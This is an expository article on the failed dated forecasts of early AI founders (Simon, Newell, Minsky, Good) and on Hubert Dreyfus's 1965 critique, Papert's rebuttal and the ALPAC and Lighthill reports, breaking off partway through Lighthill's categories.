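# The failed early predictions of artificial intelligence and Hubert Dreyfus's critique

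## What the founders of AI predicted, 1955 to 1970

Between 1955 and 1970, several founders of artificial intelligence (AI) predicted what machines would soon be able to do and gave dates, which have since passed. Forecasters still cite these predictions because hardly any other dated forecasts of human-level AI (a machine able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do) are old enough to check. The exact wording matters because later writers have shortened and misdated quotations, and may have invented one.

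### The programs behind the forecasts

Most of the forecasters worked on symbolic AI, programs that reason by applying explicit rules to symbols, such as statements of logic or pieces on a chessboard. Their central difficulty was the combinatorial explosion, the exponential growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. In chess a player typically has about 30 legal moves. One move by each side gives 30 × 30 = 900 lines of play, three moves by each side give 30⁶, or 729 million, and a game of 40 moves by each side gives 30⁸⁰, roughly 10¹¹⁸. Different lines can lead to the same position, so there are fewer distinct positions, but still far too many to search. A machine that checked 200 million lines a second would take four seconds to look three moves ahead, nearly an hour for four moves and about a month for five.

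A program can avoid searching every possibility by using a heuristic, a rule of thumb that lets it skip most of them but may also make it skip the right answer. Allen Newell had learned about heuristics as a student of the mathematician George Pólya, as Herbert Simon recalls in *Allen Newell* (1997), a memoir of his collaborator. Newell, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw used them in the Logic Theorist, a program that looked for proofs in elementary logic. It started from the theorem and worked backwards towards the axioms, choosing steps that reduced the difference between the current expression and the target. They simulated a version by hand in December 1955 and had a running program in the summer of 1956.

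The test theorems came from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. According to Dreyfus's *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the program proved 38 of 52 theorems. Simon was pleased enough to write to Russell about the work in 1956. Lewis quotes the letter in *Problem-Solving*, a review of Simon's autobiography.

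A program by the logician Hao Wang later proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes without heuristics. Dreyfus thought this significant, but it matters less than it seems to because Wang could use a decision procedure, a mechanical method certain to settle every problem of a given class. Most problems have no such procedure. Simon cared about those problems, and a program that proved 38 of the 52 theorems by educated guessing was evidence that guessing could work on them.

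### The Dartmouth proposal, 1955

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) gave the field its name. It requested funding for ten men to work for two months in the summer. John McCarthy was a mathematician at Dartmouth College, and Marvin Minsky was a junior fellow at Harvard. Their co-signatories were Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who worked at Bell Laboratories.

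The 1955 Dartmouth proposal predicted that one summer's work could bring "a significant advance" on one or more of four problems: how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. People often misdescribe it as a promise to solve intelligence in that time. Its bolder claim was a conjecture, with no date, that every feature of intelligence can be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it".

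The hope looked reasonable in 1955. The proposers thought that existing computers might be too slow and small for many of the brain's higher functions, but that the main obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". If so, a few clever people with free time could make progress without waiting for better hardware. McCarthy (1987), in *The Dartmouth Conference*, also recalled hearing of a precedent, a successful summer study on a defence topic run by the RAND Corporation. He already knew of several scientists who were approaching machine intelligence from different directions.

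The workshop disappointed McCarthy. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500, half of what he had requested. Some invitees never came, most of the others stayed briefly, and "there was no real joint work". McCarthy traced a geometry program at IBM and his own programming language Lisp to the meeting, but called the direct scientific result meagre. He had probably hoped for much more than the proposal stated. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many early forecasts in their original context for the funder Open Philanthropy, cites McCarthy's 2006 remark that the workshop fell short of his expectations mainly because "AI is harder than we thought".

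### Four predictions for 1967

On 14 November 1957 Simon spoke at the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. The talk was joint work with Newell and came out the next year as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. The audience used mathematics to schedule factories and manage stocks. Simon told them, in passages that the blog Conversable Economist reprints at length, that most of the decisions executives face are of another kind: the goals are vague, the variables are words and no known algorithm applies. Heuristic programs could now begin on those. He admitted that working examples were "still very few", and listed them: a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, the Logic Theorist, a fair checkers player, a computer that designed small electric motors, and one at the University of Illinois that composed music. On the strength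 of these, and of how fast the work was moving, he made four predictions, each "within ten years":

1. A machine "will be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition".
2. A machine "will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
3. A machine will write music that critics accept as "possessing considerable aesthetic value".
4. In psychology, "most theories" will be computer programs, or else "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

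He also made a broader prediction, without a specific deadline, that in "a visible future" machines would handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied".

The examples showed that heuristic programs could do something. They didn't show how quickly the difficulty would rise between a beginner's chess and a champion's, which the ten-year figure depended on. The mathematician Richard Bellman objected at once. In *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell* (1958), he offered would-be prophets a "Principle of Optimism": "Never make negative predictions." Simon and Newell, in *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (1958), summed up his charges as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist". Part of Bellman's objection was to saying that machines think, learn and create without defining those words. Gigerenzer and Goldstein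 report in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* that Simon and Newell answered that they meant the words in the same sense as when people apply them to humans.

**Chess.** The chess program that Newell, Shaw and Simon described in 1958 played badly. Dreyfus, who opened his critique of the field with the four predictions, records that a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves in October 1960. Simon later complained that critics who enjoyed the story had missed the program's purpose, which was to demonstrate highly selective search. This is a fair defence of the program but doesn't do much to defend the forecast, because in 1958 the same three men had cited their experience with logic and chess to argue that "only moderate extrapolation is required" to get from existing programs to ones that could prove important theorems and compose serious music.

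The chess prediction came true in May 1997, 40 years after the talk, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½. In *Re: Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, posted to a futurists' mailing list that October, Crocker (1997) objected that IBM had tuned the machine to beat one man and that it would probably not have survived the qualifying rounds for the championship. This reading of the prediction seems too strict, since Simon's listeners would have understood him to mean that a computer would beat the strongest human player in a match.

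Deep Blue may not have won in the way Simon expected. Gobet, in the obituary *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)*, reports that Simon was pleased by the result but disappointed that it had been achieved by brute force. In print, Simon gave heuristics more of the credit. In one of the two commentaries in *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), he and Toshinori Munakata compared the machine with the version Kasparov had faced a year before. Its speed had doubled. With four or five moves worth examining at each step, a doubling deepens the search by only log 2 / log 4.5, or about 0.46 of a half-move, yet grandmasters saw a qualitative change in its play. Simon and Munakata concluded that most of the improvement must have come from chess knowledge: a larger opening book, better evaluation of positions, and recognition of patterns. The argument is good, but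 it explains only one year's improvement. Deep Blue still examined up to 200 million positions a second, while by their own estimate a human player almost never considers more than 1,000 branches in choosing a move.

When the prediction about a theorem came true depends on how one reads "discover", "important" and "new", but nothing in the 1960s came close. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby praised Herbert Gelernter's geometry program, which grew out of the Dartmouth workshop, for what he considered a new proof that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. Dreyfus traced that proof to Pappus, around AD 300. Gelernter wrote in 1960 that hardly an expert would deny that "machines will be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years hence", but machines were not doing so in 1963.

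In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check the many cases in their proof of the four-colour theorem, but they had devised the argument themselves. A stronger candidate dates from 1996, when William McCune's program EQP itself found a proof of the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s, although people had posed the question and its importance is debatable.

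*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, which he had found working with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and proof as correct.

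Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a comparison from *Quanta Magazine* that bears on how much of this discovery belongs to the computer. Alpöge, an expert, guided Claude repeatedly for months, whereas most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October 2026 came from a single prompt. The OpenAI results are the better example for readers who want the machine to work alone, and the Riemann proof is better for those who care most about importance. Simon and Newell's deadline was 1967, so their prediction came true 29 years late on a generous reading and 59 years late on a strict one.

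It is unclear whether the music prediction came true, because it specified neither the critics nor a threshold. Simon thought it was nearly true when he made it, because "a competent judge" had told him that the Illinois computer's output was aesthetically interesting.

The prediction that most theories in psychology would be computer programs had not come true by its deadline. Gigerenzer and Goldstein found from the annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, a likely place for such work, that as late as 1969 the centre was running no simulations of thought. Its computer was in use for 83 hours in an average week of 1965–66, and debugging and maintenance took 56 of them. They argue that psychologists accepted the mind as a kind of computer only after personal computers reached their laboratories in the late 1970s, and Simon found that account convincing. But the view that thinking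 is computation is a weaker claim than the prediction that most theories would be programs. Gobet writes that by the end of his life Simon was disappointed to see his school of psychology give way to neural-network models and then to neuroscience.

Simon never conceded that his four predictions had failed. He told William Rapaport, in an email exchange headed *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), that they were "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that in an equivalent position he would make them again. For chess, Gobet gives the reasoning that 30 years instead of 10 is a small error factor. Chess actually took 40 years, four times as long as predicted, and the theorem took about four or seven times as long, depending on which proof one accepts. Two of the four predictions have held up well as claims about what computers would eventually do, but all four carried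 a date, and a funder or student who relied on 1967 would have planned badly.

### "Any work that a man can do"

In his most quoted sentence, Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". The sentence comes from 1960, which puts the deadline at 1980, though writers often date it to 1965, when a reprint appeared.

Muehlhauser quotes the surrounding paragraph, which is about comparative advantage, the economic principle that work goes to whoever is *relatively* best at it. Suppose a machine can process 100 invoices or dig two trenches in an hour, and a person can process one invoice or dig one trench. The machine is better at both, but it could process 50 invoices in the time it takes to dig a trench, while the person could process only one. So as long as machines are scarce, the person digs. Simon expected people to keep their greatest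 relative advantage in rough physical surroundings, in operating earth-moving equipment, in face-to-face service and in some kinds of problem solving that nobody had reduced to routine.

Muehlhauser concludes that it is unclear whether Simon had anything like human-level AI in mind, which may be too generous. As the trench example shows, people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines can do everything. Simon himself made this distinction when he wrote that machines would be "technologically" capable of any work but that "economically" people would keep certain jobs. In context, he was not forecasting mass unemployment by 1980, but his technical claim was still wrong.

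### Minsky and the *Life* article

In 1961, Minsky said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". He was 33 at the time and died in 2016. He made a firmer prediction in a 1967 book, writing that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell in the 1990s, and the forecast failed.

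People also attribute a much more extreme prediction to Minsky. It comes from a November 1970 *Life* magazine article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a mobile robot built in California. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in "from three to eight years" there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being", able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and that within months it would educate itself to genius level. Darrach reported that other researchers thought 15 years more likely.

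Minsky denied the quotation. Histories of the field that Muehlhauser consulted describe a long written rebuttal at the time, and in an interview published in 1997 Minsky called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that the article contained many imaginary or out-of-context quotations. He also said that it described the robot hurrying from office to office, although the laboratory was changing computers at the time and had demonstrated nothing. Darrach made other errors that are easy to confirm. He misspelled the robot's name as "Shaky", called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that the machine, which could barely manage a straight corridor, could explore the moon for months without instructions from earth.

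All this makes Darrach an unreliable source, but it does not prove that Minsky never made the remark, and Minsky had good reason to deny it. In the 1997 interview he said that he had really agreed with McCarthy's quip that an intelligent system might take four to four hundred years. The earliest source Muehlhauser could find for Minsky endorsing that line is from 1981, and the earliest for McCarthy saying anything similar is from 1977. The quip is also hard to reconcile with Minsky's "within a generation" in 1967. As of 2016 Muehlhauser was still asking whether anyone had a copy of the rebuttal. The quotation may be an invention, an exaggeration or something Minsky said carelessly, so it is not good evidence of what he believed.

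### I. J. Good's moving dates

The British mathematician and wartime codebreaker I. J. Good forecast more carefully than the others and revised his dates in public. In 1959 he guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which meant it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. This estimate assumed that it would come within a century, which he thought likely. He expected that such a machine could then design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. In 1962 he put the explosion at 1978 and the cost at 10 to the power 8.7 ± 1.0 dollars, or between $50 million and $5 billion. By 1965 he said only that a machine far beyond the cleverest human was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, and in 1970 he moved the date to 1994, give or take ten years.

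Between 1962 and 1970, Good's expected wait grew from 16 years to 24. He deserves credit for stating his uncertainty and updating his estimate, but his error bars were still too narrow, since even the latest ended in 2004.

### Shannon and Pierce

Not everyone near the field shared these expectations. At a 1961 panel discussion quoted by Muehlhauser, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Laboratories who said he was no expert on computers, described how limited the existing programs were. McCarthy told him his picture was static and almost completely false. Minsky offered bets on what the IBM 704, a computer of the 1950s, might do with the right programs. He doubted that with more memory the machine could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas, but he thought it possible. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

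Shannon's doubts are more interesting because he had signed the Dartmouth proposal and gave technical reasons. He told the same panel that pattern recognition and translation "may require a different type of computer than any we have today", one in which functions are spread over many components and no single part has an easily described job. Inventing it might take "very penetrating insights". In 1963 he wrote that the problem of machines smarter than people was "a long way in the future", if it ever came. He still expected remarkable advances from heuristic programming within ten or twenty years, but little that was spectacular from simulated nerve cells in that time.

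Both men were right that human-level AI was not close, but neither named a year, so their accuracy is hard to compare with Simon's. It is also unclear how typical they were, because most early papers give no timescale, the first survey of researchers came only in 1972, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to write their guesses down.

### The forecasts side by side

| Forecaster | Date | Claim | Deadline | Outcome | Reliability of the quotation |
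|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy, Minsky, Rochester, Shannon | 1955 | "Significant advance" on one or more problems | Summer 1956 | Meagre direct results | High: proposal survives |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Computer is chess champion | 1967 | Met in 1997 | High: printed in 1958 |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Important new theorem | 1967 | Met in 1996 or 2026, depending on the reading | High: printed in 1958 |
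| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Music that critics value | 1967 | No agreed test | High: printed in 1958 |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Most psychological theories are programs | 1967 | Missed | High, but some reprints cut it short |
| Good | 1959 | "Really useful artificial brain" | About 1972–1989 | Missed | Good: quoted by Muehlhauser |
| Simon | 1960 | Machines capable of any human work | 1980 | Missed | Good, but often misdated and cut from its context |
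| Gelernter | 1960 | Interesting theorems in number theory | 1963 | Missed | Good: quoted by Dreyfus |
| Good | 1962 | Explosive progress through self-designing machines | 1978 | Missed | Good: quoted by Muehlhauser |
| Minsky | 1967 | AI "substantially solved" | 1990s | Missed | Good: from his own book |
| Good | 1970 | Ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | Missed | Good: quoted by Muehlhauser |
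| Minsky, according to *Life* | 1970 | Average human intelligence | 1973–1978 | Missed | Poor: he denied saying it |

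## Dreyfus's argument of 1965 and how it has fared

In August 1964 Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave an informal talk on AI at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that had published many of Newell and Simon's papers. Paul Armer of RAND then hired him for a summer, expecting an impartial critic. Dreyfus wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, which attacked the whole field. Armer delayed the paper but decided that disliking its conclusion was not a reason to withhold it, and it came out in December 1965.

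Dreyfus asked how far anyone could program a digital computer to do what children and some animals do: play games, solve simple problems, read sentences and recognise patterns. He left aside whether robots could fall in love or be conscious. Because his question was about behaviour, the performance of later machines is evidence for or against his argument.

### Early success, then stagnation

Arthur Samuel's checkers program had beaten a former Connecticut champion, but chess programs had done badly. In 1956, a program at Los Alamos played poor but legal chess on a six-by-six board. Nine years later, the only improvement Dreyfus could see was that programs now used the full board, where they still played poorly. His best-known example was the Newell, Shaw and Simon program, which had lost to a ten-year-old.

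In problem solving, the General Problem Solver applied a more sophisticated version of the Logic Theorist's method to other puzzles, and could solve the one about getting missionaries and cannibals safely across a river. But in 1962 Newell admitted that most of the problems of organising such programs were still at least partly unsolved, and in 1963 Gelernter's forecast about number theory failed.

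Machine translation had cost the most. Five government agencies spent about $16 million on it in ten years and learned mainly that language was more complicated than anyone had suspected. Anthony Oettinger, who produced the first mechanical dictionary in 1954, now called the outlook for fully automatic, high-quality translation "grim". In pattern recognition, programs could transcribe hand-sent Morse code and identify hand-printed letters, but programmers usually had to specify which features the programs should look for.

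Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited an anthology of the field's early papers, defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the moon. He also compared AI researchers to alchemists, who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and so spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold. He pointed out that physicists did eventually make gold from lead, but by working on the atomic nucleus.

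Both comparisons illustrate the first-step fallacy, which is to treat success on a simple case as the first step of a continuous path to the full goal. The phrase does not appear in the 1965 paper. Muehlhauser quotes a 1982 article in *Fortune* that used it, and Dreyfus put it in the title of a 2012 paper, crediting the idea to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. An early success is weak evidence either way about whether the full goal can be reached, so Dreyfus needed a separate argument that there was a gap between the two.

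### Three human abilities and three traps

Dreyfus's argument starts from how people play chess. Simon had quoted a player thinking aloud, who began, "Again I notice that one of his pieces is not defended", and only then worked through possible moves. Dreyfus called the noticing "zeroing in" and the working through "counting out", which was all that programs could do. He explained zeroing in by **fringe consciousness**, William James's idea that people are marginally aware of many things they are not attending to, such as a clock whose ticking they notice only when it stops.

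Without this ability, a program faces an endless list of relevant facts. A program that has to pick the winner of a horse race can start with each horse's age, jockey and past performance, and Dreyfus allowed that it might beat the average handicapper with these alone. But a horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or a jockey may have just had a fight with the owner. If the program must check every fact that could matter, it never reaches a prediction. If the programmer fixes the list in advance, the result of some race will depend on a fact that is missing from it. Sampling extra facts at random doesn't help, because the program still needs a list to sample from. Dreyfus thought people avoid this problem because such facts stay on the fringe of consciousness until one of them matters.

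Dreyfus argued that people can plan because they can tell the essential from the inessential. Newell, Shaw and Simon had a program that planned proofs in logic by ignoring small differences between formulas. To make this possible, they themselves sorted its twelve rules into eight "essential" and four "inessential" ones before writing the program. Another program might do this sorting, but it would need its own way of telling what mattered, and so would any program written to supply that. The regress is infinite unless a person steps in. In Dreyfus's account, people avoid it because they have needs, often vague ones, and discover what matters by finding out what satisfies them.

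The third ability is **tolerance of ambiguity**. Bar-Hillel's example was the sentence "The box was in the pen", from a story about a boy looking for his toy box. Readers know at once that the pen is a playpen, since a toy box would not fit inside a writing pen. Dreyfus argued that a program that must make every meaning exact gets caught in a circle, because each word's meaning depends on a context that the words themselves make up. He found the same circle in chess. Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is ahead, and whether a forced mate is possible, but to settle some of these questions the program must already know which pieces are in danger. It can avoid the circle by using a crude definition of danger, but then it plays crudely. A human player makes the definition only as exact as the move requires.

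All three traps depend on the premise that a program can use only what somebody has written down for it as separate, exact items. This premise fairly described the programs Dreyfus had read about.

Dreyfus then sorted intelligent activity into four areas and argued that researchers had taken success in two of them as evidence that they would succeed in the others.

| Area | Examples | What Dreyfus expected of digital computers |
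|---|---|---|
| Associationistic | Memory games, trial and error in mazes, word-by-word translation | Programmable |
| Non-formal | Riddles, translating natural language, recognising varied and distorted patterns | Not programmable |
| Simple-formal | Noughts and crosses, checkers, logic that has a decision procedure, reading a typed page | Programmable, and the place to expect progress |
| Complex-formal | Chess, go, mathematics without a decision procedure | Programmable only to a small extent |

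Dreyfus recommended pairing people with machines for non-formal and complex-formal work. He thought a chess player would be formidable if he zeroed in on promising moves himself and had a computer count out the alternatives.

### The four assumptions of 1972

In 1965 Dreyfus had attributed a single "associationist assumption" to the field: that all thinking breaks down into simple, determinate operations. His book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) divided the target into four:

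- **Biological:** the brain processes information in discrete operations, with some equivalent of on/off switches.
- **Psychological:** the mind works on bits of information according to formal rules.
- **Epistemological:** all knowledge can be put in formal terms, whether or not people hold it that way.
- **Ontological:** the world consists of independent facts, which independent symbols can represent.

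He held that AI researchers treated each of these four assumptions as an axiom when it was only a hypothesis. The division matters because one assumption can be false while another is true. The 1965 paper already gave the example of a chemical solution, which settles into equilibrium without calculating anything, although a computer can solve the equations that describe it. By the same reasoning, someone could give up the psychological assumption and still hope to build an intelligent machine, so the epistemological assumption was more important for engineers.

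### Papert's memo and the MacHack game

The fullest reply came from Seymour Papert, a mathematician in MIT's AI group. In a draft memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Papert called Dreyfus incompetent on nearly every page. The memo is at least as rude as Dreyfus's paper, but several of its specific objections are good.

Papert objected to Dreyfus's horse race example, in which Dreyfus complained that a program with a limited list of facts would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert answered that any other person would too, unless he were superhumanly well informed. He called this the "superhuman human fallacy" and charged that Dreyfus had proved machines could not have unlimited intelligence, then written as if he had proved they could not have ordinary intelligence.

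Papert's reply on the circle of context is stronger still. In the equations x + y = 101 and x − y = 99, each unknown depends on the other, but adding the equations gives 2x = 200, so x = 100 and y = 1. Programmers also routinely define things in terms of themselves. The factorial of n is n times the factorial of n − 1, and the definition does not loop forever because it states separately that the factorial of 0 is 1. "Danger" in chess could work in the same way. Papert granted that ambiguity was a serious practical problem in programming computers to handle speech, vision and language, but argued that Dreyfus had mistaken his own failure to think of a method for proof that none existed.

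Papert also attacked Dreyfus's distinction between checkers and chess. Dreyfus had written that a checkers program can explore all possibilities "to a depth of as many as twenty moves". With about seven legal moves at each turn, that would be 7²⁰, or about 8 × 10¹⁶, lines of play, and a machine that examined one every microsecond would need more than 2,500 years. Samuel's checkers program was searching selectively too, so the two games differed in degree, with roughly 7 moves a turn in checkers and 30 in chess. Dreyfus never asked what a computer a thousand or a million times larger might do. Most of the programs he discussed came from a 1963 anthology of early work, which partly explains why he saw early success followed by nothing.

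Papert corrected both Dreyfus and Ashby on the origin of the geometry proof that Ashby praised and Dreyfus belittled. People at the Dartmouth workshop had found it in 1956 by working through Minsky's rules by hand. It did not come from Gelernter's program, and the papers on that program never mention it.

Papert also arranged for Dreyfus to play chess in 1967 against MacHack, a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT. Dreyfus lost badly. A computing newsletter printed the game beside his line that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", and he protested that he had been describing the present, not making a prediction. The line's present tense supports him. But he had also written that the boundary of what computers could do might be near, and that significant advances in complex-formal activities would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer. Papert argued that either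 Greenblatt's program was a significant advance, and Dreyfus's way of locating the boundary was unreliable, or it was not, and a "near" boundary still allowed for machines that played better than most people. The game was not evidence about master chess, let alone translation, but Dreyfus never had a good answer to Papert's dilemma.

### Chess, go and language

Digital computers have since done most of what Dreyfus said they could not do. Chess is the strongest evidence against him, because Deep Blue won its 1997 match largely by the methods he had criticised, run on far faster hardware. It counted out possible moves, using heuristics and chess knowledge that people had supplied. Dreyfus had partly allowed for this in 1965, when he said that only experiment could show how much progress faster machines would bring. But he had also said that there would always be games that people could win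 and machines could not.

Go has many more legal moves at each turn than chess, and the way a computer mastered it fits Dreyfus's argument better. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used neural networks, which are layers of simple units with connection strengths adjusted during training. One network suggested promising moves and another evaluated positions, while a search worked out the consequences. This looks a good deal like zeroing in followed by counting out, and nobody had written down rules for the zeroing in.

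Work on language made the same shift. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts the hand-crafted rules of symbolic AI with the data-driven learning that neural networks introduced. Language models, which are networks trained to predict text, learn from examples how context affects a word's meaning, so no programmer has to list the facts about boxes and pens. Schuering and Schmid, in *What Can Computers Do Now?*, a reassessment of Dreyfus, write that deep learning now handles image and text tasks at human level. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, holds that language models enable machines to pass the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation. Open-ended conversation falls within the area that Dreyfus called non-formal.

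These networks resemble the machine that Shannon imagined in 1961, in which functions are spread over many components. Dreyfus quoted the remark with approval, including Shannon's hope for a computer "whose natural operation is in terms of patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". But engineers built the networks as a new kind of program for the old kind of computer, and every step is a discrete, exact operation on numbers. Shannon had allowed for this too. He told the same panel that a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate the brain exactly, if anyone could describe the brain in enough detail.

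### What Dreyfus meant by "digital computer"

How much credit Dreyfus deserves depends partly on what he meant by "digital computer". Muehlhauser had expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, but concluded that Dreyfus's attack on the AI of the 1960s was "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". In Muehlhauser's view, when Dreyfus wrote that something was impossible for a digital computer, he was using the term loosely to mean a computer programmed with the symbolic methods of the day.

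Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, also admire Dreyfus's paper, calling its predictions "astoundingly prescient", particularly on ambiguity. They note that people in 1965 had good reasons to discount an outsider with no expertise in computing. But they judge him by what he wrote in the paper, that progress was bounded and that intelligent machines would have to be "non-digital automata", and set aside his later statements that he had never called AI's achievements impossible.

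The 1965 text partly supports each side. Dreyfus conceded that a digital computer could in principle simulate the brain, although he thought it hopeless in practice. He said that nothing could be done directly towards intelligent machines if such machines must be entirely different from "present digital computers", but Armstrong and colleagues omit this condition when they quote him. However, he also wrote that the digital computer "by definition lacks this ambiguity tolerance", which would mean that no program could supply it.

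Dreyfus also ruled out learning, the approach that eventually worked. He agreed with Bar-Hillel that a translating machine would have to learn about the world, but he argued that learning a language already requires the human abilities in question, because a learner must share some of the teacher's goals and activities. He concluded that "an appeal to learning cannot be used to bypass the problems". Language models have since learned from text without sharing anyone's activities, which counts against him even on Muehlhauser's reading, as the chess result does. Dreyfus claimed more than his arguments supported. They supported the narrower claim that people could not produce everyday competence by writing out the facts and rules for it, which was valuable in 1965 and has held up well.

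### Do language models vindicate him?

Components' recent *Building Heideggerian AI* credits Dreyfus's 1972 book with helping to lay the philosophical foundations of deep learning. This is generous, since researchers were already simulating networks of nerve cells when Shannon reviewed their work in 1963. Papert does no better when judged by deep learning. He grouped Dreyfus with the "romantic" cyberneticists who expected intelligence to emerge from randomly connected, self-organising machines, but today's networks start with random connection strengths and adjust them by learning.

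Yet one of Papert's arguments fits modern networks well. He imagined people watching a sealed computer sort blocks. They would find approximate descriptions of its behaviour but might never state its exact criterion, and they could easily conclude that no program could do the same. A language model resembles that computer, because its behaviour follows from exact arithmetic but nobody can write out its knowledge as a list of rules. The epistemological assumption survives if billions of fitted numbers count as putting knowledge in formal terms. If only rules that people can read count, Dreyfus was right to reject it, but the rejection no longer implies much about what computers can do.

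Dreyfus took neural networks seriously but did not expect them to succeed soon. In a 1988 article in *Daedalus*, he and his brother Stuart treated them as a real alternative to symbolic AI. They doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it shared much of the brain's structure, and thought it could not learn from its own experience without human needs and a human-like body. *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)* (Martin and Williams, 2025) applies his critique to current systems, and its title implies that some of the limits remain. A body may still matter for physical skills, but it has turned out to be unnecessary for translating or holding a conversation. In his 2012 paper on first-step fallacies, Dreyfus still saw no reason to think that researchers were making progress towards AI. His forecast failed within a few years, by the same test he had applied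 to Simon's and Gelernter's.

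## The Lighthill report and the AI winters, 1966 to 1993

Government advisers, unlike Dreyfus, had a say over AI researchers' grants. Two critical government reports, an American one in 1966 and a British one in 1973, preceded the first "AI winters", periods when funding for AI and confidence in it fell sharply after disappointed expectations.

### ALPAC and machine translation

By 1964 the US Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had been funding research on machine translation for about a decade. That year the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise them. Its chairman was John Pierce, who had asked Minsky in 1961 how long he would have to wait. Oettinger, who was by then pessimistic about machine translation, was a member.

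ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) defined machine translation as producing a useful text by algorithm, with no human translator or editor. The committee found that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text by that standard, and that "none is in immediate prospect". After eight years of work, a project at Georgetown University still needed people to correct its output, and the corrected translations took slightly longer to produce and cost more than ordinary translation. In one test, people reading raw machine translations of Russian physics were 21% slower than people reading human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower.

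The committee also reprinted sentences from a 1954 demonstration by Georgetown and IBM. These read better than the output of four systems from ten years later. In *ALPAC*, a retrospective, Hutchins (1996) calls this comparison flawed because the 1954 system handled only a small set of chosen sentences, while the later ones translated whatever text they were given. But the contrast interested the committee, which called the early results "deceptively encouraging". This is close to Dreyfus's complaint about climbing trees to reach the moon.

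The economic case for machine translation was no better. The government spent about $13 million a year on all translation, and had spent some $20 million on machine translation research over ten years. Hutchins puts the research figure nearer $12–13 million, because part of the money went to computer equipment and other work. Either sum was a lot to spend on replacing translators who were cheap and plentiful. One federal service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month.

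ALPAC still wanted the government to support computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, and Pierce suggested $2.5 to $3 million a year. But Hutchins writes that the report ended substantial US funding for machine translation for some twenty years, though he thinks people can exaggerate its impact. Projects at Harvard and the universities of Washington and Michigan had ended before the report appeared, while one at the University of Texas lasted until 1975. By the time Nelson (1967) covered the report for *Science*, only a few American institutions had machine translation projects.

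The report's forecast has proved sound. The committee thought sudden success very unlikely but did not rule it out. Victor Yngve, an MIT researcher quoted in the report, was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible but said it was "anybody's guess" how soon anyone would have the necessary knowledge. Language models now translate well, so Yngve was right to expect success without giving a date.

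### Lighthill's survey

In Britain the Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research. The AI group at Edinburgh was also pressing for an American computer, the DEC-10. The council's chairman asked an outsider, the Cambridge mathematician Sir James Lighthill, for an independent view. Lighthill, who was famous for his work on fluids, spent two months reading and consulting researchers, and finished his survey in July 1972. The council published it early the next year in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), with comments by four other scientists.

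Lighthill sorted the field into three categories:

- **A, advanced automation:** machines that replace people in particular tasks, such as reading print, translating or assembling products.
- **B, the bridge, or "building robots":** devices that mimic human abilities such as conversation, chess or hand-eye coordination without doing a useful job. Lighthill thought this work needed to justify itself mainly by what it fed into A and C.
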